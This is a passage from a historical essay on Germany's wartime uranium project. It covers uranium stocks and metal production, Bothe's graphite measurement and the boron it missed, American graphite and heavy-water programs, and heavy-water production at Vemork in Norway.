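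Speer's figure of about 1,200 tons is the best supported of the three estimates of what Germany seized in 1940. It fits the Stassfurt find, with about 200 tons left over for whatever Germany had used, moved or lost. The figure of about 1,000 tons could be the same stock, counted after some of it had gone. A total of 3,500 tons would leave some 2,500 tons missing. The Soviet Union also removed uranium from Germany in 1945, but it would have had to find more than twice as much as the Americans did to account for them.

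### Auer's oxide and Degussa's metal

The ore from Joachimsthal went mainly to the Auer company, which made gas masks and processed rare earths at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Its head of research was Nikolaus Riehl, a physicist trained by Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner. Before the war Riehl offered the Army Ordnance Office the company's experience with uranium and thorium. The Army ordered pure uranium oxide, which Auer made at Oranienburg until American bombers wrecked the works in March 1945.

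Auer's parent company, Degussa of Frankfurt, turned the oxide into metal. The CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, an account of later efforts to track Riehl's group in the Soviet Union, credits the metal to Auer instead. Since Degussa owned Auer, the disagreement is less serious than it looks. The CIA account also gives the process, which was to heat uranium oxide with calcium. In its simplest form the reaction is:

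UO2 + 2Ca → U + 2CaO

Ames used calcium only in its first trials in 1942 and soon replaced it with magnesium for production. It also started from uranium fluoride instead of oxide. The reaction then leaves calcium or magnesium fluoride, which melts at a temperature that a sealed vessel can reach, so the heavier uranium sinks through it and collects as a solid lump. Reducing the oxide with calcium leaves calcium oxide (lime), which melts at about 2,600 °C. It therefore stays solid and traps the uranium as small grains, which workers have to wash out and melt or press together. For this reason, Degussa supplied much of its early uranium as powder. Powdered uranium burns easily, and in December 1941 it caught fire and destroyed an experimental vessel at Leipzig.

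American chemists who analyzed captured cubes of the metal thought it was terrible. According to the CIA account, it was full of oxides and voids, though fairly pure by non-reactor standards. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, measured the density of a surviving cube at 18.5 grams per cubic centimeter, compared with 19.0 for solid uranium. They put the impurities at the equivalent of 7.1 parts per million of boron. The voids hardly mattered, since in their simulation of the last German pile, fully dense metal would have raised the multiplication factor k by less than 0.001. The impurities mattered more, since in simulated graphite piles, pure uranium would have raised k by between 0.01 and 0.02, which is a lot when the whole margin above 1 is a few hundredths.

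Degussa made about 13.7 tons of uranium metal during the war, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which takes the total from the historian David Irving. Ames alone made 882 tons. Reed's survey of wartime piles gives some idea of how much metal Germany had at each stage.

| Date | Place | Uranium in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1940 | Hamburg | 0.2 tons of oxide |
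| Late 1940 | Heidelberg | 4 tons of oxide |
| Winter 1940–41 | Berlin | 6.8 tons of oxide |
| Autumn 1941 | Leipzig | 0.14 tons of oxide |
| May 1942 | Leipzig | over 0.75 tons of metal powder |
| Summer 1942 | Gottow, near Berlin | about 25 tons of oxide |
| By spring 1944 | Gottow | 0.23 tons, then 0.56 tons, of metal cubes |
| 1944 | Berlin | 0.9 to 2.1 tons of metal plates |
| Early 1945 | Haigerloch | 1.5 tons of metal cubes |

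Popp and colleagues describe the 6.8 tons in Berlin as the most fuel in any German pile. That seems to overlook the 1942 Gottow experiment, in which Kurt Diebner's Army group poured oxide into 6,802 cells in a block of paraffin wax. Reed, a co-author of the 2026 paper, gave a figure of 25 tons for that experiment in his own survey.

The plates and cubes came from two rival groups. Werner Heisenberg's group in Berlin preferred flat layers of uranium, while Diebner's group preferred cubes 5 cm on a side. Cubes worked better, for the same reason Fermi's lumps did, and Heisenberg's group used Diebner's cubes in the final pile at Haigerloch.

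### Where the surviving metal came from

Most of the German metal went into American stocks after the war, but a few pieces survived in Germany. In 1998 a German radiation-protection office examined a cube found in the south of the country and sent it to a European Commission laboratory in Karlsruhe. Two years later a piece of plate, 18 cm wide and 1 cm thick, was found at a physics institute in Heidelberg. Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues (2015), in *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, analyzed both, together with a slice of a cube from the museum at Haigerloch and some uranium salt from Hahn's wartime laboratory. All the uranium they tested for enrichment had the natural share of uranium-235.

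The metal was dated by the decay of uranium-234, a rare isotope present in all natural uranium, into thorium-230. Refining removes the thorium, so freshly made metal contains almost none. The ratio of thorium-230 to uranium-234 then rises by about 2.8 parts per million a year, and dividing the measured ratio by this rate gives the age. The method needs very sensitive instruments, because even after 60 years there is only one thorium-230 atom for every 6,000 atoms of uranium-234. The plate was dated to August 1940, give or take about four months. The most precise result for a cube was September 1943, give or take six months, and the other cube results fell between then and June 1944, with wider margins.

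To identify the mine, the laboratory examined traces of rare earth elements that had survived refining. These elements are chemically similar, so their relative amounts change little between ore and metal. Joachimsthal ore has an anomalous amount of europium and progressively less of the heavier rare earths. In Shinkolobwe ore, the amounts form a bell-shaped curve with no europium anomaly. The cube, the plate and Hahn's salt all matched Joachimsthal ore.

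Strontium isotopes also suggest that the uranium came from Joachimsthal, but they are weaker evidence than the rare earths. The ratio of strontium-87 to strontium-86 is between 0.703 and 0.707 in Joachimsthal ore and 0.711 in an old sample of Congo concentrate. Mayer and colleagues measured 0.704 in the cube and 0.707 in the salt, each with an uncertainty of about 0.003, and 0.708 in the plate, with an uncertainty of 0.001. These values rule out a match with the Congo sample, though only narrowly for the salt.

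The metal also contained plutonium, at about 1.5 parts in 100 trillion. Uranium ore naturally contains a little plutonium because neutrons underground convert some of its uranium-238. The Joachimsthal ore the laboratory tested had about six times as much as the metal, and refining had probably removed the rest. If all 13.7 tons of German metal had the same concentration, the total was about 0.2 micrograms of plutonium, compared with 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

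This result rules out a pile that ran long enough to make useful amounts of plutonium from this metal. It does not prove that no German pile ever went critical, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Mayer and colleagues calculated that a run like the first one at Chicago, half a watt for four and a half minutes, would have increased the plutonium already present by only about a twentieth, which was too little for their measurements to detect.

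Germany made reactor metal from Czech ore even though it held hundreds of tons of Belgian uranium. The plate is easy to explain because it dates from within a few months of the capture of the Belgian stocks, and Auer was already processing Joachimsthal ore. The cubes are more informative because they show that Degussa was still casting metal from Joachimsthal uranium more than three years after Belgium fell. The sample is very small, and Belgian uranium may well have gone into other batches or into the oxide for the Gottow experiment. But Germany did not depend on the Congo's ore for its metal, which is consistent with so much of that ore still being at Stassfurt in 1945.

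### How much of its uranium Germany used

If every experiment in the table used fresh oxide, the oxide experiments took about 36 tons, containing 31 tons of uranium. Von Droste's uranate contained just over 1 ton, and the metal adds 13.7, for a total of about 46 tons of uranium, equivalent to 54 tons of black oxide. Joachimsthal could have supplied that in about three years at its prewar rate. With the Belgian seizures included, at the lower estimate of their grade, Germany had at least some 510 tons of oxide, and its experiments used about a tenth of it. These figures leave out scrap and other losses in making the metal, but those losses would have had to be several times larger than the metal output to change these results substantially.

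Speer's use of uranium in ammunition also suggests that nobody in Berlin was saving it for reactors. In the summer of 1943 Portugal stopped supplying wolframite, the ore of tungsten, which the Germans used for the solid cores of armor-piercing ammunition. Speer ordered the use of uranium instead, which is nearly as dense. He would probably not have done this if he had thought that a shortage of uranium was delaying an important weapon.

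A large stock is also poor evidence of a large reactor program. Auer took over a French company and shipped its entire supply of thorium to Germany, according to ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996), which draws on a memoir by Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos. Thorium is another possible nuclear fuel, so the Alsos team feared that German research was further along than they had thought. Auer wanted the thorium for radioactive toothpaste, which it hoped to sell after the war.

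At the lower estimate, the stocks Germany seized in Belgium contained about 350 tons of uranium, enough for only one Hanford pile, which held 227 tons of metal. A German program on the American scale would eventually have needed more. Germany never came close to using up its supply. The uranium left at Stassfurt alone was at least twenty times what Degussa turned into metal during the whole war.

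### Was the shortage one of metal?

The case that Germany was short of purified metal is stronger. Ore had to be refined into metal before a reactor could use it, and any serious attempt to make plutonium would have required far more metal than Germany produced. Popp and colleagues point out that Degussa's entire wartime output would have supplied only half of the 27 tons with which X-10, the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, first went critical. At the average German rate of around 3 tons a year, loading a single Hanford pile would have taken more than seventy years.

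But the supply of metal did not necessarily limit the pace of the work Germany was actually doing. In 1942 Heisenberg and his Leipzig colleague Robert Döpel estimated that a first reactor would need about 10 tons of solid uranium metal and 5 tons of heavy water to achieve a chain reaction. Degussa's total output exceeded 10 tons, though some was lost in accidents, including more than 0.75 tons in an explosion at Leipzig in June 1942, and the rival groups divided up much of the rest.

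Park and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion. They count about 1,110 cubes, weighing 2.57 tons, held by all the German groups, and calculate that a critical pile would have needed at least 2.99 tons. But their count leaves out the uranium plates. Reed (2019) writes in *A note on German uranium stores* that much of Germany's uranium was in plates, most of which probably went to the United States after the war. The last plate experiment in Berlin, in late 1944, contained about 1.25 tons. Added to the cubes, those plates would have been enough for the smallest critical pile in the calculation, provided that Degussa had not already turned some of them into cubes and that there was time to recast them all.

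Output was low partly because the government had asked for so little. Popp and colleagues put the budget of the whole uranium project at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Ames had a better process and far more money. Germany had the ore, a working if mediocre process and an experienced company, and the Soviet Union later had Riehl's group make uranium in a new plant near Moscow. If the German government had wanted a production reactor, it could probably have obtained more metal, though building the plants under Allied bombing would have been slow.

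Uranium metal was the binding constraint only if more of it would have helped. Park and colleagues simulated the Haigerloch pile with different numbers of uranium cubes in the same 1,400 liters of heavy water. Adding cubes brought the pile no closer to a chain reaction, and in some arrangements moved it further away, because there was already too little heavy water for the uranium in the tank.

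## Why German reactors depended on heavy water and American ones did not

Germany was short of heavy water in 1945 because it had given up on graphite three years earlier. The Americans used graphite in Chicago Pile 1 and in every pile that made plutonium for a bomb. For decades the usual explanation was a single mistake by Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg. In January 1941 he measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got too high a figure. On this account, his error led Germany to wrongly rule out graphite and depend on the heavy-water plant in Norway.

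In Ermenc's *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, recorded in August 1967, Heisenberg blamed Bothe's result on air between the graphite blocks, because the nitrogen in air absorbs neutrons. He also admitted that nobody had checked the result, as there were too few research groups to do any experiment twice.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, reexamined the wartime reports and concluded that Bothe's graphite really was too impure for a reactor. In 2020 Reed still attributed the German choice to an "experimental error", but he, Popp and their colleagues now call the measurement "absolutely correct". That is too generous, because Bothe came fairly close to the true absorption of his graphite but was wrong about what caused it.

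### The measurement

Physicists express the chance of a nuclear reaction as a cross section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ cm²). Carbon's cross section is a few thousandths of a barn (millibarns) for absorbing slow neutrons and several barns for scattering them. A slow neutron in graphite therefore bounces off nuclei hundreds of times before one absorbs it.

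Bothe worked out the absorption from the diffusion length L, which describes how far slow neutrons spread through a material before its atoms absorb them. Strong absorption shortens L because it ends the neutron's path sooner. Strong scattering also shortens it, because the path doubles back more often. With N as the number of atoms per cubic centimeter, σs as the scattering cross section and σa as the absorption cross section, the relation is:

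σa = 1 / (3 N² σs L²)

Calculating σa from a measured L requires assuming a value for σs. If that value is a fifth too low, the calculated σa will be about a quarter too high.

Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen built a sphere 110 cm across from blocks of Siemens electrographite, a grade for electrical equipment and probably the purest carbon that German industry made in quantity. They put a neutron source in the center and lowered the sphere into a tank of water. Some neutrons slowed in the water and drifted back into the graphite, becoming scarcer toward the center as the graphite absorbed them. To isolate these neutrons, Bothe and Jensen took measurements with and without a layer of cadmium around the sphere to keep slow neutrons out, then subtracted one result from the other.

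The returning neutrons were 1.36 times as dense 50 cm from the center as they were 6 cm from it, which gives a diffusion length of 36 ± 2 cm. Heisenberg had predicted that carbon would have an absorption cross section of only 3 millibarns, which would have given a diffusion length of 61 cm and a ratio of only about 1.11.

The graphite contained about 8.4 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimeter, and Bothe took the scattering cross section to be 4 barns. The formula then gives:

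σa = 1 / (3 × (8.4 × 10²²)² × 4 × 10⁻²⁴ × 36²) ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷ cm²

This is 9.1 millibarns, and Park and colleagues give Bothe's result as 9.2. In April 1940 Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist in Berlin, had calculated that layers of uranium and carbon would stop multiplying neutrons if the carbon's absorption cross section reached 7.8 millibarns. Siemens graphite seemed to be well over that limit.

### What the modern values change

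Bothe used too low a value for carbon's scattering cross section. It came from a 1935 measurement at Columbia, which Heisenberg and Fermi also used. Modern simulations give 4.93 barns, which lowers Bothe's absorption cross section from 9.2 millibarns to about 7.5. Calculating the diffusion length more precisely from his data gives 35.4 cm instead of 36, which raises the absorption cross section to 7.7 millibarns.

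That is just under Höcker's limit of 7.8, but the graphite was still not usable. The uncertainty of 2 cm in the diffusion length could shift the result by almost 0.9 millibarns in either direction, much more than the gap between the two numbers. Höcker's limit was also based on rough wartime data, and it applied to layers of infinite extent. A real pile leaks neutrons, so it would have needed a much better margin. Siemens graphite absorbed about 2.4 times as many neutrons as pure carbon, and even twice as many is close to the point where a chain reaction becomes impossible. Park and colleagues cite a 1980 calculation by a former student of Bothe's, who found that a pile of Siemens graphite would have had to be so much larger than Chicago Pile 1 that it would have been impractical.

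A separate measurement supports the corrected figure. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen and later Giessen, examined the light from a sample of Bothe's graphite as it vaporized in an electric arc. He found about seven boron atoms and at most a few tenths of a cadmium atom per million carbon atoms. Pure carbon has an absorption cross section of 3.15 millibarns per atom. Boron's is 619 barns per atom under the conditions of Bothe's experiment, so seven parts per million add 4.3 millibarns. Cadmium at a tenth of a part per million adds another quarter of a millibarn, for a total of 7.7 millibarns.

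Given this agreement, Heisenberg's air gaps are not needed to explain the absorption. Park and colleagues argue that 1% of air in the sphere would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, which the data rule out. But that figure is correct only if the 1% is by weight, and that much air would have taken up about 14 times the volume of the graphite. Realistic gaps would have made almost no difference. Even air filling a tenth of the sphere would have increased the absorption by only about 1%.

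### Why the boron disappeared

Bothe went wrong in the next step, when he tried to find out whether the carbon or its impurities were absorbing the neutrons. He and Jensen burned 3.6 kg of the graphite in a platinum furnace, which left 3.3 grams of ash. They pressed the ash into a disk and measured how many slow neutrons it absorbed. If impurities in the ash had accounted for all the absorption above Heisenberg's prediction, the disk would have absorbed about 25% of the neutrons, but it absorbed 7%.

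Bothe therefore attributed only 1.7 of the 9.2 millibarns to impurities and the other 7.5 to carbon itself. The true value for carbon is less than half that. His mistake implied that no amount of purification would make carbon a good moderator, and he wrote that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly be used unless the uranium was enriched.

He had considered whether some impurity had escaped during burning. The manufacturer had already heated the graphite to about 2,400 °C, far hotter than the furnace for the ash, so he reasoned that any impurity that had survived the first heating would survive the second. Hermann Schüler, a spectroscopist in Berlin, had also found no boron in an earlier sample of electrographite.

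The reasoning fails because burning changes the boron chemically. Boron in coke is mostly boron carbide, a very stable compound. Some of it breaks down when the coke turns to graphite, and single boron atoms replace carbon atoms in the growing crystals. Without oxygen, they stay there even at very high temperatures. When the graphite burns, the boron combines with oxygen to form boron oxides, which escape as gas. Chemists worked out this mechanism only in the 1950s.

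Fermi ran into the same problem in the first days of January 1941, about two weeks before Bothe and Jensen finished their report. In December 1940 Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the National Carbon Company, had measured 0.78 parts per million of boron in graphite from the Speer Carbon Company. When Fermi measured the ash's neutron absorption, he found only 0.53 millibarns, less than half the 1.22 millibarns MacPherson had reported.

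On 17 January Leo Szilard, Fermi's collaborator at Columbia, suggested to MacPherson that most of the boron might be leaving with the combustion gases. Szilard was right, but MacPherson replied that any such loss would be small, which was essentially Bothe's view. In April Hanle made the same suggestion as Szilard in a report to the German Army.

The Americans were better placed partly because MacPherson had measured the boron before anyone burned the graphite, so they knew that some was missing. They also benefited from a mistake in April 1940, when Fermi and Herbert Anderson calculated that pure carbon had an absorption cross-section of 3.0 millibarns, very close to the modern figure. They had used ordinary commercial graphite, whose cross-section was more than 5 millibarns by the corrected values. Park and colleagues attribute the low result mainly to the assumption that cadmium stops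 only the slowest neutrons, when it also stops some faster ones. Fermi's team got 4.9 when it repeated the measurement in 1942, but by then the project was committed to graphite.

### Better coke and hotter furnaces

Manufacturers make graphite by pressing coke, the solid carbon left after heating coal or oil, and baking it in an electric furnace without air. Coke from petroleum is usually purer than coke from coal. Raising the furnace temperature from 2,400 to 3,000 °C boils off much of the iron and calcium but hardly any of the boron, so manufacturers need low-boron coke to make low-boron graphite.

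The table compares Siemens graphite with the American grades, using the values that Park and colleagues recalculated. Equivalent boron is the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the graphite's impurities combined.

| Graphite | Ash | Absorption as first reported, millibarns | Absorption corrected, millibarns | Equivalent boron, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens electrographite | 0.092% | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
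| National Carbon AGX | 0.075% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| U.S. Graphite DCC | 0.053% | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Speer | 0.045% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| National Carbon AGOT | 0.030% | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | – | 3.2 | 0 |

Siemens graphite had nearly five times as much equivalent boron as AGOT, the grade that National Carbon developed for Fermi, and about twice as much as the worst American grade. Most of the improvement from AGX to AGOT came from the coke. Petroleum coke from the Kendall company in Pennsylvania, used in both AGOT and Speer's graphite, reduced neutron absorption by 1.0 millibarn compared with AGX. Hotter furnaces reduced it by another 0.4 millibarn.

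Speer had noticed Kendall's coke while trying to make its electrodes conduct better. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists from the pile project, Norman Hilberry and Samuel Allison, visited the company and asked it to leave out the pitch and coal-based coke that it normally added. These materials brought in impurities, but without them Speer got only half as much graphite from its coke. In May 1942 a test pile with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995.

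Speer Carbon was too small to supply the 250 tons the next experiment required, so Hilberry went to National Carbon and offered its president Priority X, the highest rating in the war economy. No graphite order had previously ranked above C. Within a week the War Production Board had taken over the company's capacity. National Carbon raised its furnaces to about 3,000 °C, doubled the baking time, machined the blocks dry and had the workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, the day Chicago Pile 1 went critical.

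Siemens had used American petroleum coke too, until imports ended in January 1940, and then turned increasingly to coal-based cokes. By 1945 its furnaces also reached 3,000 °C, probably to compensate for the poorer coke, but the higher temperature did not remove the boron.

It is less certain that the loss of American coke spoiled the graphite Bothe tested. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, EPJ H's summary of the study, describes this graphite as made from coal, but the study does not establish that. Few Siemens records survive, and Bothe's blocks, which he tested a year after the imports stopped, could have come from older stock. If they did contain American coke, ordinary imports would not have been enough, and Germany would have needed something as pure as Kendall's.

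Park and colleagues also emphasize that the steel industry was desperately short of coke. Hitler told his advisers that the war was lost if a lack of coke kept steel output from rising as planned. The shortage explains why a speculative physics project had little claim on industry, but the obstacles to making reactor graphite were purity and priority, not the amount of coke required. Even at several tons of coke per ton of graphite, the 350 tons of graphite in a pile like Chicago Pile 1 would have required coke equal to a negligible fraction of Germany's fuel deficit, which ran to tens of millions of tons.

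### The Army's review of February 1942

In December 1941, after the Soviet counterattack outside Moscow, the German Army told its uranium researchers that it could justify their work only if the work was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, put the Army's deadline for results at nine months. The Army Ordnance Office then reviewed the whole project in a report dated 28 February 1942, *Energy Production from Uranium*.

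The reviewers quoted Bothe's value of 7.5 millibarns for carbon and wrote that a pile could not work with it. They added that a later examination had found a little boron in the graphite, so the true value was probably lower. But they still rejected carbon because they considered it practically impossible to make it any purer. They named heavy water and beryllium as the remaining candidates.

They were optimistic about heavy water. By their figures, the Norwegian plant had made only 20 liters a year at the start of the war, but had since expanded to a ton a year and was preparing to make 4 or 5 tons. They also thought new processes could produce many times the Norwegian output within Germany, at reasonable cost. The Army handed the project over to the civilian research authorities, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water.

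### How much of the charge against Bothe survives

The review weakens the familiar account, because the Army knew about the boron and still rejected graphite. Doubts about carbon from before Bothe's experiment weaken it further. In February 1940 Heisenberg wrote that it was now doubtful that even pure carbon would work in a pile. That April, Höcker calculated that carbon would give about a tenth of the neutron gain of heavy water. Popp and colleagues date the Army's basic decision for heavy water to May 1940, eight months before Bothe's experiment, but they also write that the Army based it on that experiment. These statements cannot both be literally true. The Army most likely already preferred heavy water in 1940 but kept graphite as an alternative, since Bothe was still recommending a carbon pile that June.

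In *Nazis and the Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker rejects the story of Bothe's mistake for a different reason. He argues that Germany chose heavy water because the Norwegian plant seemed able to supply enough for the first stage at relatively low cost. This fits the optimism of the Army's review. It is also compatible with the finding that German graphite was too impure, because a program with a promising supply of heavy water, the better moderator, had little reason to spend years improving its graphite.

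Still, Hanle's work could have convinced German physicists that they needed purer carbon. He pointed out in April 1941 that boron might explain the whole difference between Bothe's result and Heisenberg's prediction. Park and colleagues calculate that if Bothe had known the boron content and used 4.5 barns for scattering, as he did when he published the work in 1944, he would have found about 5.0 millibarns for pure carbon, almost exactly the American value of 4.9 and well below Höcker's limit.

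Graphite free of boron would have been hard to find. Georg Joos, Hanle's senior colleague at Göttingen, had passed a 300-ampere current through graphite in 1940 without driving out the boron. The chlorine treatment that can remove it dates from 1947. Joos did find that carbon made from sugar contained less than one part per million of boron, and he proposed making a few kilograms for tests. But a pile the size of Chicago Pile 1 would have required more than 800 tons of sugar even if no carbon was lost, and sugar carbon was also much less dense than graphite.

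In 1947 Erich Höhne, a former Siemens factory director, wrote to Heisenberg that his company could have supplied purer graphite for research at any time, if anyone had asked. Höhne was probably thinking of hotter furnaces, which would have reduced the ash but left the boron. His letter is therefore better evidence that nobody asked than that Siemens could have supplied suitable graphite. None of the German reports that Park and colleagues translated describes anything like Szilard's persistent questioning of graphite makers.

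The German project can still be criticized for failing to follow up, but the fault lay more with its organization than with Bothe. He apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly, because the Army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred people in the project, scattered over 22 institutes in 12 cities, with few occasions to discuss their work. In 1941 the Army was still in charge and not yet demanding quick results, so there was time to look for better carbon, but by February 1942 there was little interest in doing so. Even a successful search would not have led quickly to a bomb. Heisenberg told Ermenc that a German graphite pile could not have run before the end of 1943, and that a plutonium-producing reactor would have taken at least two or three more years.

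### The American backup

The Americans nearly chose heavy water too. In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Fermi that heavy water should perhaps be the favorite until they had reliable data on carbon. In early 1941, when the missing boron was still unexplained, he again thought heavy water or beryllium looked more promising than graphite. The US government therefore paid for heavy water, code-named P-9, as well as graphite.

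The first P-9 plant was at Trail, British Columbia, where the mining company Cominco was already splitting water to make hydrogen. Ordinary hydrogen comes off more readily than deuterium, so the remaining water becomes richer in deuterium. Cominco added equipment to enrich it further. The company signed the contract in August 1942 and began production in June 1943.

The chemical company DuPont, which was to build the plutonium plants, wanted a larger reserve of heavy water in case big graphite piles proved unworkable. It built three more plants to produce it at Army ordnance works in West Virginia, Indiana and Alabama. Construction began in January and February 1943, after Chicago Pile 1 had shown that graphite worked. The plants used distillation, because heavy water boils at a slightly higher temperature than ordinary water. The method was inefficient, but DuPont knew it would work on a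 large scale.

The three American plants averaged about a ton of heavy water a month, less than half of what DuPont had planned. According to Popp and colleagues, they still made about 20.5 tons by the end of September 1945, and Trail made just over 10 by the end of that year. Building and running all four plants cost about $27 million, a little over 1% of the Manhattan Project's total. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, that was more than six times the budget of Germany's entire uranium project.

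Chicago Pile 3, the first heavy-water pile to go critical, started up in May 1944. It held 6.3 tons of heavy water, roughly six months' output from the American plants, and ran at 300 kilowatts. At the Hanford piles' rate of plutonium production per megawatt, it would have needed more than seventy years to make enough for a bomb. The Americans used it for research and made their plutonium in graphite piles.

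If graphite had failed, heavy water could not have replaced it immediately. A production pile would have had to run at far more than 300 kilowatts, and would probably have needed much more heavy water than Chicago Pile 3 held. At a ton or two a month, filling several such piles would have taken a long time unless the Army built more plants. But the delay would have depended on American spending and engineering, not on supplies from Norway.

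Control over the supply of a material limits only those who cannot use a substitute. In 1940 the Norwegian plant was the only large source of heavy water for any country. It stopped mattering to the American program once the Americans had graphite that worked and their own heavy water plants. The graphite supply was also vulnerable, since the best American grades all relied on coke from one company. But that company was in Pennsylvania, so the government could give the project first claim on its output.

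Germany had no graphite to use in place of heavy water, so its best protection against losing the Norwegian supply would have been to build heavy-water plants at home. The Army's reviewers thought this possible in February 1942, but Germany did not build the plants in time. According to Walker, by the time Norwegian production stopped, it was too late to start making either heavy water or pure graphite in Germany.

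## The removal, sabotage and bombing of Norwegian heavy water

Germany's heavy water came from Vemork, a power station and chemical plant in a steep valley near the town of Rjukan, in southern Norway. Between March 1940 and February 1944, the French removed its stock and the Allies made four attempts to destroy the plant or its product.

### How Vemork made heavy water

In the late 1920s Norsk Hydro, the fertilizer company that owned the plant, adopted the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. German factories got their hydrogen from coal. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) explains that Norway had very little coal but the cheapest hydroelectric power in Europe, because large mountain lakes kept its waterfalls supplied all year. Norsk Hydro therefore got its hydrogen by electrolysis, splitting water with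 an electric current, and by 1929 Vemork had the largest electrolysis plant in the world.

A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. Electrolysis concentrates it, as at Trail, by leaving more of the deuterium behind. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, gives a typical separation factor of six, meaning that the ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen is six times as high in the water as in the gas leaving it. If a cell starts with amounts H₀ of ordinary hydrogen and D₀ of deuterium, and H and D remain later, then:

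D / D₀ = (H / H₀)^(1/6)

By Waltham's figures, 2,700 liters of ordinary water yield one liter that is 10% heavy water. The 2,700 liters initially contain about 0.39 liters of heavy water. According to the formula, 27% of the deuterium remains when only about 1/2,700 of the ordinary hydrogen is left, which is the 0.1 liters in the product. The other 73% has escaped with the gas.

This loss hardly mattered early in the process, because the gas contained less deuterium than ordinary water and the factory needed the gas to make ammonia. But once the water in a cell had more than six times the deuterium concentration of ordinary water, the gas was richer in deuterium than ordinary water too. Vemork therefore had hundreds of units that burned the gas back into water and condensed it, so that its deuterium could go through the cells again. The water became richer in deuterium as it passed down through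 a seven-story building to a small set of high-concentration cells in the basement.

Vemork could produce heavy water cheaply because the ammonia business already paid for most of the electrolysis. Leif Tronstad, a chemist in Trondheim, and Jomar Brun, who ran the company's hydrogen research, had proposed collecting it as a by-product. The first order, in August 1934, was for a liter at a concentration of 0.43%. By January 1935 the plant was selling heavy water over 99% pure, mainly to research laboratories, at about 50 cents a gram, a tenth of the American price.

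### The French loan of March 1940

In January 1940 the German chemical company I.G. Farben, a shareholder in Norsk Hydro, ordered 25 kg of heavy water. It also offered to buy the whole stock and asked about increasing production tenfold. Norsk Hydro asked what the heavy water was for, got no clear answer and turned the offer down.

Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on chain reactions, heard about the German approach and asked his government to get the heavy water first. A French bank controlled a majority of Norsk Hydro's shares, so the armaments minister sent one of the bank's executives, Jacques Allier, to Oslo. On 9 March Norsk Hydro's general manager, Axel Aubert, agreed to lend France the entire stock of 185.5 kg free of charge. He also agreed to reserve the plant's future output for France if the first experiments succeeded.

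Allier booked seats on flights to both Amsterdam and Scotland. German fighters forced the Amsterdam plane to land in Hamburg, where a search found nothing, because Allier had flown to Scotland with ten of the 26 cans. French agents brought the other 16 two days later. All the cans were in Paris by 18 March, three weeks before Germany invaded Norway.

When France was about to fall, Joliot's colleague Hans von Halban drove the cans to central France, where the cans were briefly stored in two prisons. Convicts serving life sentences loaded them for the journey to Bordeaux. There Halban and another colleague, Lew Kowarski, boarded the *Broompark*, a British coal ship. The cans traveled on deck, strapped to pallets that would float if the ship sank. Joliot stayed behind and, when questioned, said that the heavy water was on a neighboring ship that a mine had sunk. The cans were stored in a London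 prison before going to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge.

Halban and Kowarski tested a mixture of the heavy water and uranium oxide there in December 1940. They measured about 1.05 neutrons for each one they started with and estimated that a self-sustaining pile would need 3 to 6 tons of heavy water.

The loan caused no deaths and deprived Germany of about a year and a half of production, since Vemork was then making 10 kg a month. But the French had taken only the existing stock, and Germany soon controlled the plant and could make more.

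### Expansion under the Germans

I.G. Farben took control of Norsk Hydro after the invasion. According to the physicist and historian Per Dahl, interviewed in NOVA's *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005), the Germans doubled the number of high-concentration cells from nine to 18. They also wanted to recover the deuterium that was escaping with the gas. Paul Harteck and Hans Suess, chemists in the German uranium project, developed an exchange process to do this. When hydrogen gas meets water over a catalyst, the two swap atoms:

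HD + H₂O → H₂ + HDO

At equilibrium, the ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen is three or four times higher in the water than in the gas. Gas on its way to the ammonia factory can therefore enrich the water going into the cells.

In 1941 the Germans made Norsk Hydro install an exchange plant at its own expense. Hydro's *1943*, the company's history of the sabotage, credits new installations using a German method with raising output to 100 kg a month by the start of 1942. Waltham describes the exchange plant as still under construction at the end of that year. The German Army's review of February 1942, which Park and colleagues translated, fits his account better because it treats the new process as the next step for a plant already making a ton a year. Most of the first increase therefore probably came from changes to the electrolysis, though doubling the last cells alone would not explain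 a tenfold rise.

The table shows output at different dates. The prewar and planned figures come from the Army's review, and the late 1941 figure comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017).

| Date | Output as reported | Kilograms a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 20 liters a year | about 2 |
| Early 1940 | 10 kg a month | 10 |
| End of 1941 | about 4 kg a day | about 120 |
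| Early 1942 | 1 ton a year, or 100 kg a month | 83–100 |
| Planned in February 1942 | 4–5 tons a year | 330–420 |
| March to July 1943 | none | 0 |
| After the raid of 16 November 1943 | none | 0 |

The prewar figure of 20 liters a year is too low for the last months of peace. At that rate, even if the plant had sold none of its heavy water, it would have accumulated about 110 kg in five years, less than the French took.

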